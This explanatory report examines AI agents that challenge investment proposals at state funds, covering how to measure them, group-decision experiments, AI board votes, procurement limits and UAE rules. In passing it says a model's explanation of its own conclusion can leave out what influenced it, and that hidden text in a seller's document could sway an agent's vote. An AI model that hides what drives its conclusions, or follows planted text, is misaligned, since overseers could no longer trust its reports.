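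The easiest measure is factual accuracy. The fund can check every claim in the agent's objections against the documents, then report the share of claims that are wrong and the share of objections that contain an error. False claims that something is missing should count as errors too. Accuracy doesn't measure importance, so an agent can score perfectly by raising only trivial points.

The fund can test whether an agent's objections matter by asking experienced investors to read a proposal and list their own objections before they see the agent's. A second group then marks every objection as valid or not and serious or not, without knowing which came from the agent. The fund counts the valid, serious objections that only the agent raised.

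Research on scientific reviews suggests that the agent would raise some objections that people don't. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), AI reviewers complained more often about weak comparisons with earlier methods, while humans complained more often about computing costs. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that AI and human reviewers bring out different aspects of a paper, and that instructing the AI to review like an expert reduced the difference without removing it. The second group has to judge the objections that only the agent raises, because they aren't necessarily important. The fund should also count the serious objections that only the people raised, because it would miss those by relying on the agent.

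Counting the proposals that change because of the agent comes closer to measuring its financial value. The committee's secretary could record whether an objection led to a lower price, a new contract term, more due diligence or a rejection. But a persuasive objection can change a proposal even when it is wrong, especially if members trust the agent too readily, so somebody has to check afterwards that the objection was sound.

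The fund tests an agent on old proposals, some of which it has altered, for instance by raising a growth rate in one spreadsheet cell or deleting a cancellation clause from the summary. Because the fund planted these errors, it knows what the agent should find. It should also include unaltered proposals to measure how often the agent raises a false alarm. The altered copies need clear labels that the agent can't see, so that nobody later mistakes them for real records.

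*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works on a larger scale. The researchers planted more than 4,000 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and had experts check that each error was realistic. On errors that required reasoning across a document, such as a growth rate in the text that conflicts with a later table, GPT-4o found 57%, but only 28% of its reports in this category were correct. Human testers found 44%, and 85% of their reports were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones should do better. A fund still needs to measure both the share of planted errors found and the share of reports that are correct, because the first alone would have made GPT-4o look better than the people. Performance also fell sharply as documents grew longer, so a fund should plant its errors in full-length proposals.

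The fund could run a trial to find out whether the committee decides better with the agent than without it, which none of these measures shows. The agent would write a report on every proposal, and a random draw would decide whether the committee sees it. People who don't know the result of the draw would then compare the two groups by how many proposals the committee changed, how many serious problems it found, and eventually how the deals performed.

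If the reports doubled the share of proposals that the committee changes, from 25% to 50%, the trial would need about 115 proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 20 large deals a year, that would take almost six years, though including smaller purchases could shorten the trial considerably. Withholding a report could also mean withholding a warning of fraud, so one person outside the committee should read the sealed reports and release any that reveal something the fund can't responsibly ignore. Analysts should keep those proposals in the group the draw assigned them to, because removing them would make the withheld group look safer than it was.

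Sealed reports on deals that go ahead also give the fund a fairer test of the agent's objections than the rest of its record, because the agent can't have influenced the committee's decisions on those deals. If the lift company is among them and its customers cancel three years later, the fund can open the report and check whether the agent warned of this.

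## What an assigned objector does to a group's decision

A correct objection helps a fund only if the committee gives it the right weight. Members might ignore it, follow it without checking, or stop looking for problems themselves because the agent does. No published study compares an investment committee's decisions with and without a challenging agent, and Waleed Al Muhairi's view that MAIA has improved disagreement at Mubadala is one insider's impression. The rest of the evidence comes from older experiments on people who played devil's advocate and newer ones on AI in small groups, usually of strangers.

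### Why doubts go unspoken

The deal team has spent months on the lift company, getting to know its managers and turning down other work, and a rejection would make that time look wasted. Even honest team members will produce an overly optimistic proposal if they settle each doubtful point the way they hope.

The committee is supposed to correct for this, but its members have their own reasons to keep quiet. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people agree in public while disagreeing in private when others outnumber them or have power over them. If the chair has praised the lift company and four colleagues have nodded, a junior member who doubts the growth forecast may say nothing. The agreement then looks wider than it is, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak.

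Silence can also keep facts from the group. For example, one member might have heard that the company's largest customer is unhappy but not mention it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows more than what only one person knows. On an investment committee, that shared knowledge comes mostly from what the deal team wrote.

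The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who has studied dissent for decades, said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a challenger frees other people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. If so, even a mediocre AI agent could do some good. A fund could give the job to a person, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that constantly playing the antagonist is hard on a team member. That person may later need help from a colleague whose deal they attacked.

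### What human devil's advocates achieve

In the classic experiment, published in 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had 120 business students work on a company's strategy in small groups, each using one of three methods. Some groups talked until they agreed. In others, half the members drafted a recommendation and the other half attacked it as devil's advocates. The remaining groups held a structured debate, in which the half that attacked the recommendation also had to develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

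Both conflict-based methods produced better recommendations than consensus, and structured debate led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. These differences matter for a committee that meets every few weeks for years.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), a follow-up with new data, compared groups with their own members working alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or structured debate did better than the average of their members, but consensus groups didn't. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison of methods with fast-advancing middle managers, and conflict again led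 to better decisions than consensus. Those managers are probably the closest match to an investment committee in the experiments described here, though they had no real money at stake.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy, Charles Schwenk found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who hadn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

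Nemeth's experiments are less encouraging because they compared the assigned objector with a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Participants read arguments about a compensation case that they believed came from one another, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Each participant learned that at least two others shared her preference for a low award. Another person either agreed too or argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always identical, but some participants heard that they were the dissenter's true opinion and others that the experimenter had asked for them.

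When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced an assigned objector mainly produced further support for the view they already held, as Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) recall in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Their own experiment tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Some groups didn't know, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the advocate didn't. The researchers counted and rated the solutions that people came up with. Sincere, unprompted dissent did better than all three versions, including the one in which the advocate believed the argument.

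These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned objector can be better than none and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. A fund can't order sincere dissent, so an assigned objector may be the best it can arrange for every deal.

### Whether an AI can dissent sincerely

Everyone on the committee knows the agent's job is to object, so Nemeth's evidence suggests that its argument will prompt less fresh thinking than the same argument from a worried colleague. Stronger arguments might make up for this handicap but wouldn't remove it, because it came from people knowing that the objector was assigned rather than from the argument itself.

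Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, suggested that a language model could avoid this problem by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member in an awkward position. A model could plausibly spare people the awkwardness, but it is hard to accept that its opposition was genuine, since the researchers' instructions told it which side to oppose.

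An AI differs from a role-playing colleague in ways that might matter. According to Nemeth, role-play is weak because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A colleague playing a part may run out of things to say or signal with a smile that the exercise is over. An agent can answer each reply with more evidence, though it may give way too easily under pressure. People also won't suspect it of objecting because of a grudge against the deal team.

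A fund could also have the agent assess the deal first and argue against it only if it judges the deal to be bad. Its objection would then be more informative. Members might also see it as more like a real opinion, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments below compares an AI that has to object with one that reached its own conclusion.

### Groups with an AI objector

Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of an AI devil's advocate using GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They put 350 people into 120 groups, mostly of three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone made a private prediction, saw the prediction of a deliberately flawed AI model, discussed the case and predicted again. In some groups the devil's advocate challenged the majority's opinion, and in others it challenged the AI model's prediction. The devil's advocate either asked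 its questions at the start or joined in throughout.

Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the AI model's prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small (0.135 standard deviations) and only just significant, which is weak evidence when four versions were tested. Challenging the majority had no clear effect. The successful version may be the better comparison for the fund, even when its committee already likes a deal, because an agent that attacks a deal team's proposal is challenging a recommendation from outside the committee. People in the groups with that version rated their own performance and teamwork lowest in the experiment, although they had performed best.

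Córdova and colleagues reported a much larger effect in November 2026. Their experiment had 138 groups of three choose among three job candidates. Each person knew facts that the others didn't, and those facts favoured a different candidate for each person, so a group had to pool its knowledge to find the best one. GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It didn't know the candidates' ratings. With GPT-5, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

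It is impossible to tell how much of this gain came from the devil's advocacy, because most groups also received summaries. In addition, a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people to agree, which is almost the opposite of what a challenging agent is meant to do.

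Still, the experiment shows how an AI could help without knowing more than the committee. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. An agent that asks "does anyone know this company's customers?" might prompt a member to share a fact she had kept to herself. Groups were equally accurate when the AI messaged each member privately, but people preferred the shared messages.

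Unlike the previous two experiments, one by Lee and colleagues gave some participants power over others. It involved 96 people in 24 groups. Three "seniors" in each group would decide whether the one "junior" got a bonus, and the researchers gave the two roles reasons to prefer different options. In one version, an AI posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. Juniors in that version felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the outcome. One said the AI's dissent meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group".

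That is the effect Nemeth would predict, but across the whole experiment the final decision followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors experienced this version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Some participants doubted the AI was worth having. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior in a similar experiment said that if the outcome stays the same, people may as well save the energy.

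A second version let the junior send doubts secretly to the AI, which posted them as its own. But juniors' sense of safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale, partly because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. If a fund offered its members such a channel, colleagues might take a doubt less seriously because it came from a machine.

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) report the harshest result, in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They put 905 people into groups of three in which one or two members might be an AI, without telling them. With two people and one contrarian AI, psychological safety (roughly, whether people feel able to speak up) fell by 0.67 standard deviations, and raters scored the discussion 0.86 lower. Yet on the one task with an expert solution, ranking items for survival in the cold, people in these groups improved by 0.88 standard deviations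 more than people in all-human groups. They showed no significant gain on the ethical and creative tasks.

The gain may not have come from the opposition, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also did better on the survival task. Tone may partly explain the damage. Yan and colleagues' contrarian used more negative and moralising language than the humans, whereas Lee and colleagues had their AI ask questions and avoid a confrontational tone. A committee would also know that its agent is an AI, and people may take criticism from software less personally than from what they believe is a colleague.

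### One advocate or two

In the experiments above, the AI joined a discussion, but other researchers have had AI systems argue in front of people who then judge the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending the true claim and one the false, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI that defended one claim, whether or not it was true, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

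Those final scores differ by only nine points, and with fewer than a hundred judges per method, the difference could be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single AI adviser, with human judges reaching 70.1% accuracy after debates. A lone advocate probably helps so little because people hear one good case and have nothing to test it against.

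The deal team argues against the challenging agent, so the agent isn't quite a lone advocate. But in Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides were the same model with the same limit of 100 words per turn, whereas a deal team facing a capable AI may be badly outmatched. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and skilled humans try to change people's minds about British policy questions. The humans included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

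The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Experienced investors should therefore be harder to sway than these participants, and a deal team in a meeting can speak instead of typing.

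The agent and the team should get equal space. If the agent gets one page, the team should get one page to reply and enough time to write it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* makes the plausible but untested proposal that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much overloads people until they stop using the system.

### What a committee gains and what it can lose

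The strongest argument for an AI objector is that a fund can use it on every deal. It costs little, can read every contract in the file, and has no career to protect. The older experiments suggest that assigned opposition is better than none, so an agent that only matched a human devil's advocate would still be useful for any deal that now faces no organised opposition.

Members can lose this benefit by ignoring the agent. One senior in Lee and colleagues' study said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This reaction seems to be common. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a contribution when they thought an AI had made it, although this effect was smaller in groups with many AI agents. A committee might get used to its agent in the same way. Until then, the committee could ask the deal team to answer each serious objection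 in writing, so that members at least see the reply before dismissing the objection.

Members can also defer to the agent too readily. Earlier work that Chiang and colleagues cite found that groups rely on an AI's recommendations even more than individuals do. Members of an investment committee are further tempted to defer because, if they approve a deal that the agent opposed and it fails, they will be on record as having been warned. Rejecting the deal is safer, since hardly anyone will notice the profit the fund didn't make.

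A fund could therefore reject sound deals because of a fluent argument. Suppose the lift company's growth forecast is right, but the agent writes a polished page about new rivals entering the market. False alarms are common even with a useful agent, and the members may have no quick way to tell that this is one. They reject the deal, and another investor buys the company. The policy experiments suggest that such a page could sway many people, but they can't show how often it would sway investors who have watched hundreds of deals succeed and fail.

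The slowest harm to appear would be that people stop objecting because the agent does it for them. A member who used to read the contracts may leave them to the agent, and the committee would then miss whatever the agent misses. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this in their 20-minute discussions, where juniors sent about as many messages with the AI's counterarguments as without them, but such a habit would take months to form. Córdova and colleagues similarly warn that groups might lose the ability to organise their own discussions. No experiment cited here lasted long enough to test for either effect.

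On balance, an AI objector is worth trying, provided that the committee treats its output as a reason to examine the proposal more closely. It could help most with proposals that now face the least opposition, such as those a powerful executive supports, but members are also most likely to dismiss its objections in those cases.

### Before or after members record their own view

Some of these harms depend on when members read the objection. In the Chiang, Córdova and Carro studies, people recorded a private answer before reading the objection, but none of the studies tested the opposite order. The choice of order therefore rests on indirect evidence.

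Showing members the objection first helps them ask better questions, because a member who knows about the cancellation clause will read the rest of the lift proposal differently. But it also gives everyone the same starting point, which makes their judgments less independent. Suppose each of five members is right about 70% of deals, and they err independently. A majority vote would then be right 84% of the time. If all five adopt the view of an agent that is also right 70% of the time, the committee is right only 70% of the time. Real members are less independent to begin with, since they read the same proposal and often share a background, so adopting the agent's view would lower their accuracy by less. Members may also assume that the agent's list of problems is complete.

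Recording members' views first protects their independence. It also lets a junior member commit to a doubt before the chair has spoken, and helps the fund detect a gradual harm. If members' own lists of doubts get shorter every year, they are probably leaving it to the agent to find problems.

People may defend what they have written down. Nemeth's participants responded to an assigned objector by reinforcing their existing view, and a recorded vote to approve could make that worse. Keeping the first view private and asking for a probability should help. Someone who gave the lift company a 65% chance of earning the required 10% a year can move to 45% without admitting a mistake.

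A reasonable procedure would have each member read the proposal and privately write down a probability and a main doubt. The members would then read the agent's objection and the team's reply, and privately give a second probability before any discussion. Carro and colleagues' results support collecting a second private answer. When they combined judges' answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate left individual judges' accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

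Discussion can still help a committee. Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same debate and had little to tell one another, whereas Córdova and colleagues' groups could find the right candidate only by talking. Investors are somewhere in between. The chair could start with the members who changed their probabilities most, since they have probably noticed something, and then ask whether anyone knows something about the company that isn't in the papers.

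Plain factual errors are an exception to this order. If the agent finds that the proposal misstates last year's earnings, and a person confirms the error, the team should correct the figure before anyone on the committee reads the proposal, because five independent opinions based on a wrong number don't help the fund.

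## Who keeps the authority to decide

As far as outsiders know, the agents Maria Sanchez described in Sharjah only challenge investment proposals, and people make the decisions. A fund could give an agent less power or much more, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has already given an AI a vote.

### Six degrees of authority

The table shows what an agent could do about the purchase of the lift company at each degree of authority.

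| Authority | What the agent could do | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Explain the growth forecast when a member asks | MAIA, as Mubadala first described it |
| Object unasked | Present a case against every deal | Probably the Sharjah agents, possibly MAIA |
| Require a written reply | Keep the deal off the agenda until the team has answered | None known |
| Vote | Cast one vote for or against the purchase | SKAI, in Kazakhstan |
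| Block a deal | Stop the purchase even if every member wants it | None known |
| Carry out a deal | Sign the contract and pay the $1,000m | None known for a large deal |

MAIA's role depends on whether it objects to every deal or only when a member tells it to, and Waleed Al Muhairi's accounts don't make clear which it does. Like MAIA, Aiden Insight, the AI observer on the board of International Holding Company, has no vote.

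The UAE's federal government also gave its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory role. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the system would join the Cabinet and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026 (The National, 2025). It is unclear whether "government companies" include those owned by a single emirate, such as Mubadala.

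In October 2025, the Kazakh fund Samruk-Kazyna went further and presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent director with voting rights, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance questions. SKAI's training material includes the fund's internal documents since 2008. It uses a Kazakh language model on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan, so the data stay in the country.

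Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the first board meeting in which SKAI took part. The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. This is ordinary board business. It is unclear whether SKAI also votes on individual purchases or has ever changed an outcome. Fergana News asked whether SKAI's seat was just a publicity stunt.

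Even a real vote may give SKAI little power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it after seven people. If all eight have one vote each, a proposal needs a majority and the chair can't break ties, SKAI's vote matters only when the people split four to three in favour. SKAI can then block the proposal by voting against it, which produces a tie. If the people split four to three against, SKAI's support also produces only a tie, so the proposal still fails.

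### Whether an AI should vote

An AI's vote would be harder to ignore than its comments. It would also commit the agent to a clear position, which the fund could later compare with how the deal turned out. The agent could vote against a deal the chair likes, which a junior member might not dare to do.

But these advantages depend on the agent being free to vote either way. An agent assigned to argue against every deal would presumably vote against every deal. On a committee of five people and one such agent, a proposal needs four of the six votes, so four of the five people have to support it instead of three. The fund could get the same result without an agent by requiring four votes out of five.

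The change could also be expensive. Suppose the fund considers 80 good deals and 20 bad ones, and each of the five people judges a deal correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If a deal needs three votes, they approve about 67 of the good deals and three of the bad ones. If it needs four, they approve about 42 of the good deals and fewer than one of the bad. If each good deal makes $50m and each bad one loses $100m, total profit falls from about $3.0 billion to $2.1 billion.

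A voting agent would therefore have to judge each deal on its merits, and there is little evidence that agents can do this for private deals. Models can also give different answers to the same question. If an agent supports the lift deal in six runs out of ten, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a yes.

Other people could also influence the vote. Someone could edit the agent's instructions, a seller's document could contain hidden text, or the supplier could release an update between two meetings.

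The most serious objection is that an AI can't answer for a loss of public money. Suppose the committee splits evenly on the lift company, the agent casts the deciding vote for the deal, and the fund loses $400m. Auditors can question the members who voted for the deal, and the government can dismiss them. The government can also switch off the agent, but the agent loses nothing. The supplier's contract probably limits how much the supplier has to pay, and the members can point out that the deal would not have gone through without the AI. Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making* quotes Abdullah Al Falasi, who heads the Dubai government's human resources department, as saying that AI "cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions".

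Members of human committees also share blame, and they may face no penalty for an honest mistake. But they know they may have to explain their votes later, which gives them a reason to be careful. A fund could make one named member answer for the agent's vote. That member would then want the right to change the vote, and the agent would again only be giving advice.

Requiring the deal team to reply in writing offers most of the benefits of a vote with fewer of these problems. The team has to answer the objection, the fund has a record to check later, and the members remain free to approve the deal. The useful agent in the earlier example raised a serious objection to 40% of proposals, so a committee that considers 20 large deals a year would read about eight replies, which is a small burden. When a figure doesn't match its source, the fund could also let the agent delay the proposal until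 a person has checked the figure.

### What the speakers in Sharjah advised

Both speakers on the panel wanted organisations to hand authority to AI systems slowly. According to Al Bayan, Sanchez said organisations should do this in stages, starting with low-risk tasks, and should be able to review the systems' decisions and trace the reasons for them.

In the first stage, a wealth fund could have the agent check the figures in proposals. To follow her advice on accuracy criteria and security tests, the fund might decide beforehand that no more than one in 200 of the errors the agent reports may be false, and try to mislead the agent with altered documents. If the agent passed, it could start sending objections to the committee. The fund would also need to test whether the objections were important before requiring the deal team to answer them.

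Reviewing an agent's decision is easier than tracing the reasons for it. Anyone can check whether a cancellation clause is in the contract, but a model's explanation of its own conclusion can leave out what influenced it, as in the earlier tests with users' preferences. The fund should therefore rely on reasons that a person can check against the documents.

Rima Samaan of Microsoft advised organisations to redesign a few procedures and test them before expanding, with senior management leading the work. She wanted people to remain responsible for final decisions, and she wanted security controls that let an organisation trace what its agents do and hold the agents to account for the results. Holding an agent to account can probably only mean correcting it or taking it out of use. The person who gave it the task would still have to explain a loss.

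An organisation has to know which agent did what to trace an agent's work. Okemwa (2026) reports in *You need to give them identities* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that agents need identities. If the challenging agent uses its own account to open the lift company's contracts, the log shows that the agent opened them, but if it borrows an analyst's account, the log may show only the analyst's name.

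Samaan's advice also suited her employer, Microsoft. Al Bayan reported in September 2026 that the company would start hosting Agent 365, its platform for governing and securing agents, in the UAE in October, the month of the panel. The advice is still sensible, and a fund can follow it with another company's software.

### Buying laptops and buying companies

The panel's other application was procurement, the buying of goods and services an organisation needs for its own work. An agent can safely have more authority in procurement than on an investment committee.

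Suppose the fund needs 40 laptops at about $1,500 each. A cautious division of the work might look like this:

| Step | What the agent may complete | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write the specification and check the budget | Spending the $60,000 |
| Supplier search | Ask known suppliers for prices | Any supplier new to the fund |
| Comparison of bids | Compare prices, warranties and delivery dates, and recommend a bid | The choice of supplier |
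| Order | Send the order on the fund's standard terms | Any change to those terms |
| Payment | Match the invoice with the order and the delivery record | The payment, and any change of bank details |

For a $200 keyboard from a known supplier, the agent could complete all five steps within a spending limit. For larger purchases, payment needs the strictest control, because the fund can often cancel an order but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The agent that chooses the supplier shouldn't be able to change the bank account that receives the money.

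Small purchases suit an agent because they are frequent, easy to check and mostly reversible. Suppose the fund places 2,000 orders a year at $2,000 each, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. Staff would notice most of the 20 mistakes within days, when the wrong cable arrives or an invoice doesn't match, and could send the goods back. Losing the full value of all 20 orders would cost the fund $40,000. The fund would also know the agent's error rate within a few months and could adjust the spending limit.

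A billion-dollar deal has none of these advantages. If the investment loses a tenth of its value, the fund loses $100m, 2,500 times the loss in the procurement example. The loss may take five years to appear, and the fund can't return the company to the seller. The fund makes perhaps 20 such deals a year, so it has few chances to learn from the agent's mistakes.

Some procurement is closer to an investment deal. The fund can't easily get out of a ten-year contract for a data centre, and its staff may need years to find out whether they chose well. With small orders, an agent that slightly favours one supplier could cost the fund a lot over thousands of purchases without any single one looking suspicious, so somebody should review the pattern of purchases as well as individual ones.

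Inception sells a product for this work, (In)Business Procurement, which combines live analysis with an AI assistant that staff can talk to. G42 and other organisations in Abu Dhabi use it. Inception's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, told Shyam that at G42 the product had shortened the time needed to find suppliers and agree contracts by up to 40%, cut costs by 7% to 10%, and achieved more than 90% compliance in contract management.

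These are a seller's figures about its own parent company. "Up to 40%" is the best case and could be far above the average. Koshy didn't say what compliance was before, so the 90% could be a large improvement or none. Still, a customer can check such figures within months by comparing its own prices and waiting times.

Koshy said Inception's products distinguish between low-risk operational tasks and high-impact strategic decisions, which fits Sanchez's advice. Koshy didn't explain how the procurement software makes that distinction, or which steps it can complete without approval.

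### The rules for a state fund in Abu Dhabi

On 8 December 2026 the UAE announced a federal decree-law on the use of AI by federal entities. It requires human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures, and bars AI systems from taking over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, also mentions transparency, cybersecurity and the protection of individual rights.

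The decree-law probably doesn't bind the fund Sanchez described, because the UAE is a federation, and Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi rather than to the federal government. If a fund chose to follow the same principles, an agent could still object to a deal and require a reply, but it couldn't block the deal on its own authority. It's doubtful whether the agent could have a vote, since that vote could decide the outcome in a divided committee.

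Abu Dhabi's funds are subject to the emirate's laws and to their boards. Mubadala's executives haven't explained what those laws require of AI in an investment decision, so it is unclear whether people make the final decision there because they must or because the fund prefers it. The one hint is Khaldoon Al Mubarak's remark to the Washington forum, reported by Pasquali, about a possible vote for MAIA. It suggests that he saw who decides as the fund's own choice, though he may not have been thinking about the law.

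Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* reports that Al Mubarak and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, both sit on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Both have a direct interest in the AI policy they help shape, because Al Mubarak runs a fund that uses AI and Xiao runs a company that sells it. The head of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body, later joined the council, according to the same outlet's *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. This could provide some independent scrutiny, but the reports don't describe any rules the council has made for investment committees.

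The UAE and the World Economic Forum opened a dialogue on general principles for using AI agents in government strategy the day before the Sharjah panel, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*. Such principles usually have no legal force, though a state fund might adopt them anyway.

### Agents in half of the federal government

The federal government wants agents to do more than advise. In 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a plan to move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the government would judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

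The Cabinet then told each ministry and federal entity to form a team for the change, led by its minister or head. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet also approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 employees. In November it approved a strategy and FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run their agents. Microsoft is one of the platform's first 17 partners, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* reports that Inception42 is also supplying the federal government with agents, which the company says will carry out complex tasks "with limited human intervention".

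This will be hard to reconcile with the new decree-law. If a federal agency receives 10,000 applications a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people, and two minutes is only long enough to find the most obvious mistakes. The agency will be tempted to check only a sample, or to approve whatever the agent proposes. The press reports don't make clear whether a sample would satisfy the decree-law. A minister whose assessment depends on fast adoption also has a reason to keep reviews light.

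The plan is therefore a poor model for an investment committee. A committee with 20 large deals a year can spend days on each, and that time costs little compared with the sums at stake, so saving it would be a weak reason to hand a decision to an agent.

### What happens to analysts' work

The speakers in Sharjah predicted that every employee would manage a group of AI agents. Samaan said staff would assign tasks to the agents, monitor their performance and check their results. Everyone would need skills that organisations now expect mainly of managers, such as dividing up work and judging how well it was done.

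Neither speaker is reported to have given job figures, and Mubadala's executives haven't said whether MAIA has changed the number of analysts the fund employs. In June 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would reshape tasks rather than abolish jobs, according to Al Bilad's *Microsoft: AI will reshape job tasks, not abolish jobs* (2026). This was an opinion given in response to a debate about his earlier forecasts, so it is weak evidence about analysts at a wealth fund.

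The effect will depend partly on how long people need to check the agents' work. If an analyst needs five hours to check a financial model that would have taken 18 hours to build, as in the *FrontierFinance* test, the fund saves 13 hours of the analyst's time. It could employ fewer analysts, examine more deals, or have the same analysts call more of the lift company's customers. The extra calls would probably help the committee most.

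An agent that challenges proposals also creates work for people. The deal team has to answer its objections, and others have to confirm the errors it reports, maintain its instructions and test it on old proposals. Much of this work requires experience, but the agent takes over tasks that junior analysts learn from. An analyst who has built 50 valuations knows where to look for optimistic assumptions, and may sit on the investment committee 15 years later. If analysts only manage agents instead, they may not know when to overrule one.

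Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, argues that institutions have to maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust. A fund could do this by having junior analysts write their own case against some deals before they read the agent's. That would use some of the time saved, but it would give the analysts practice.
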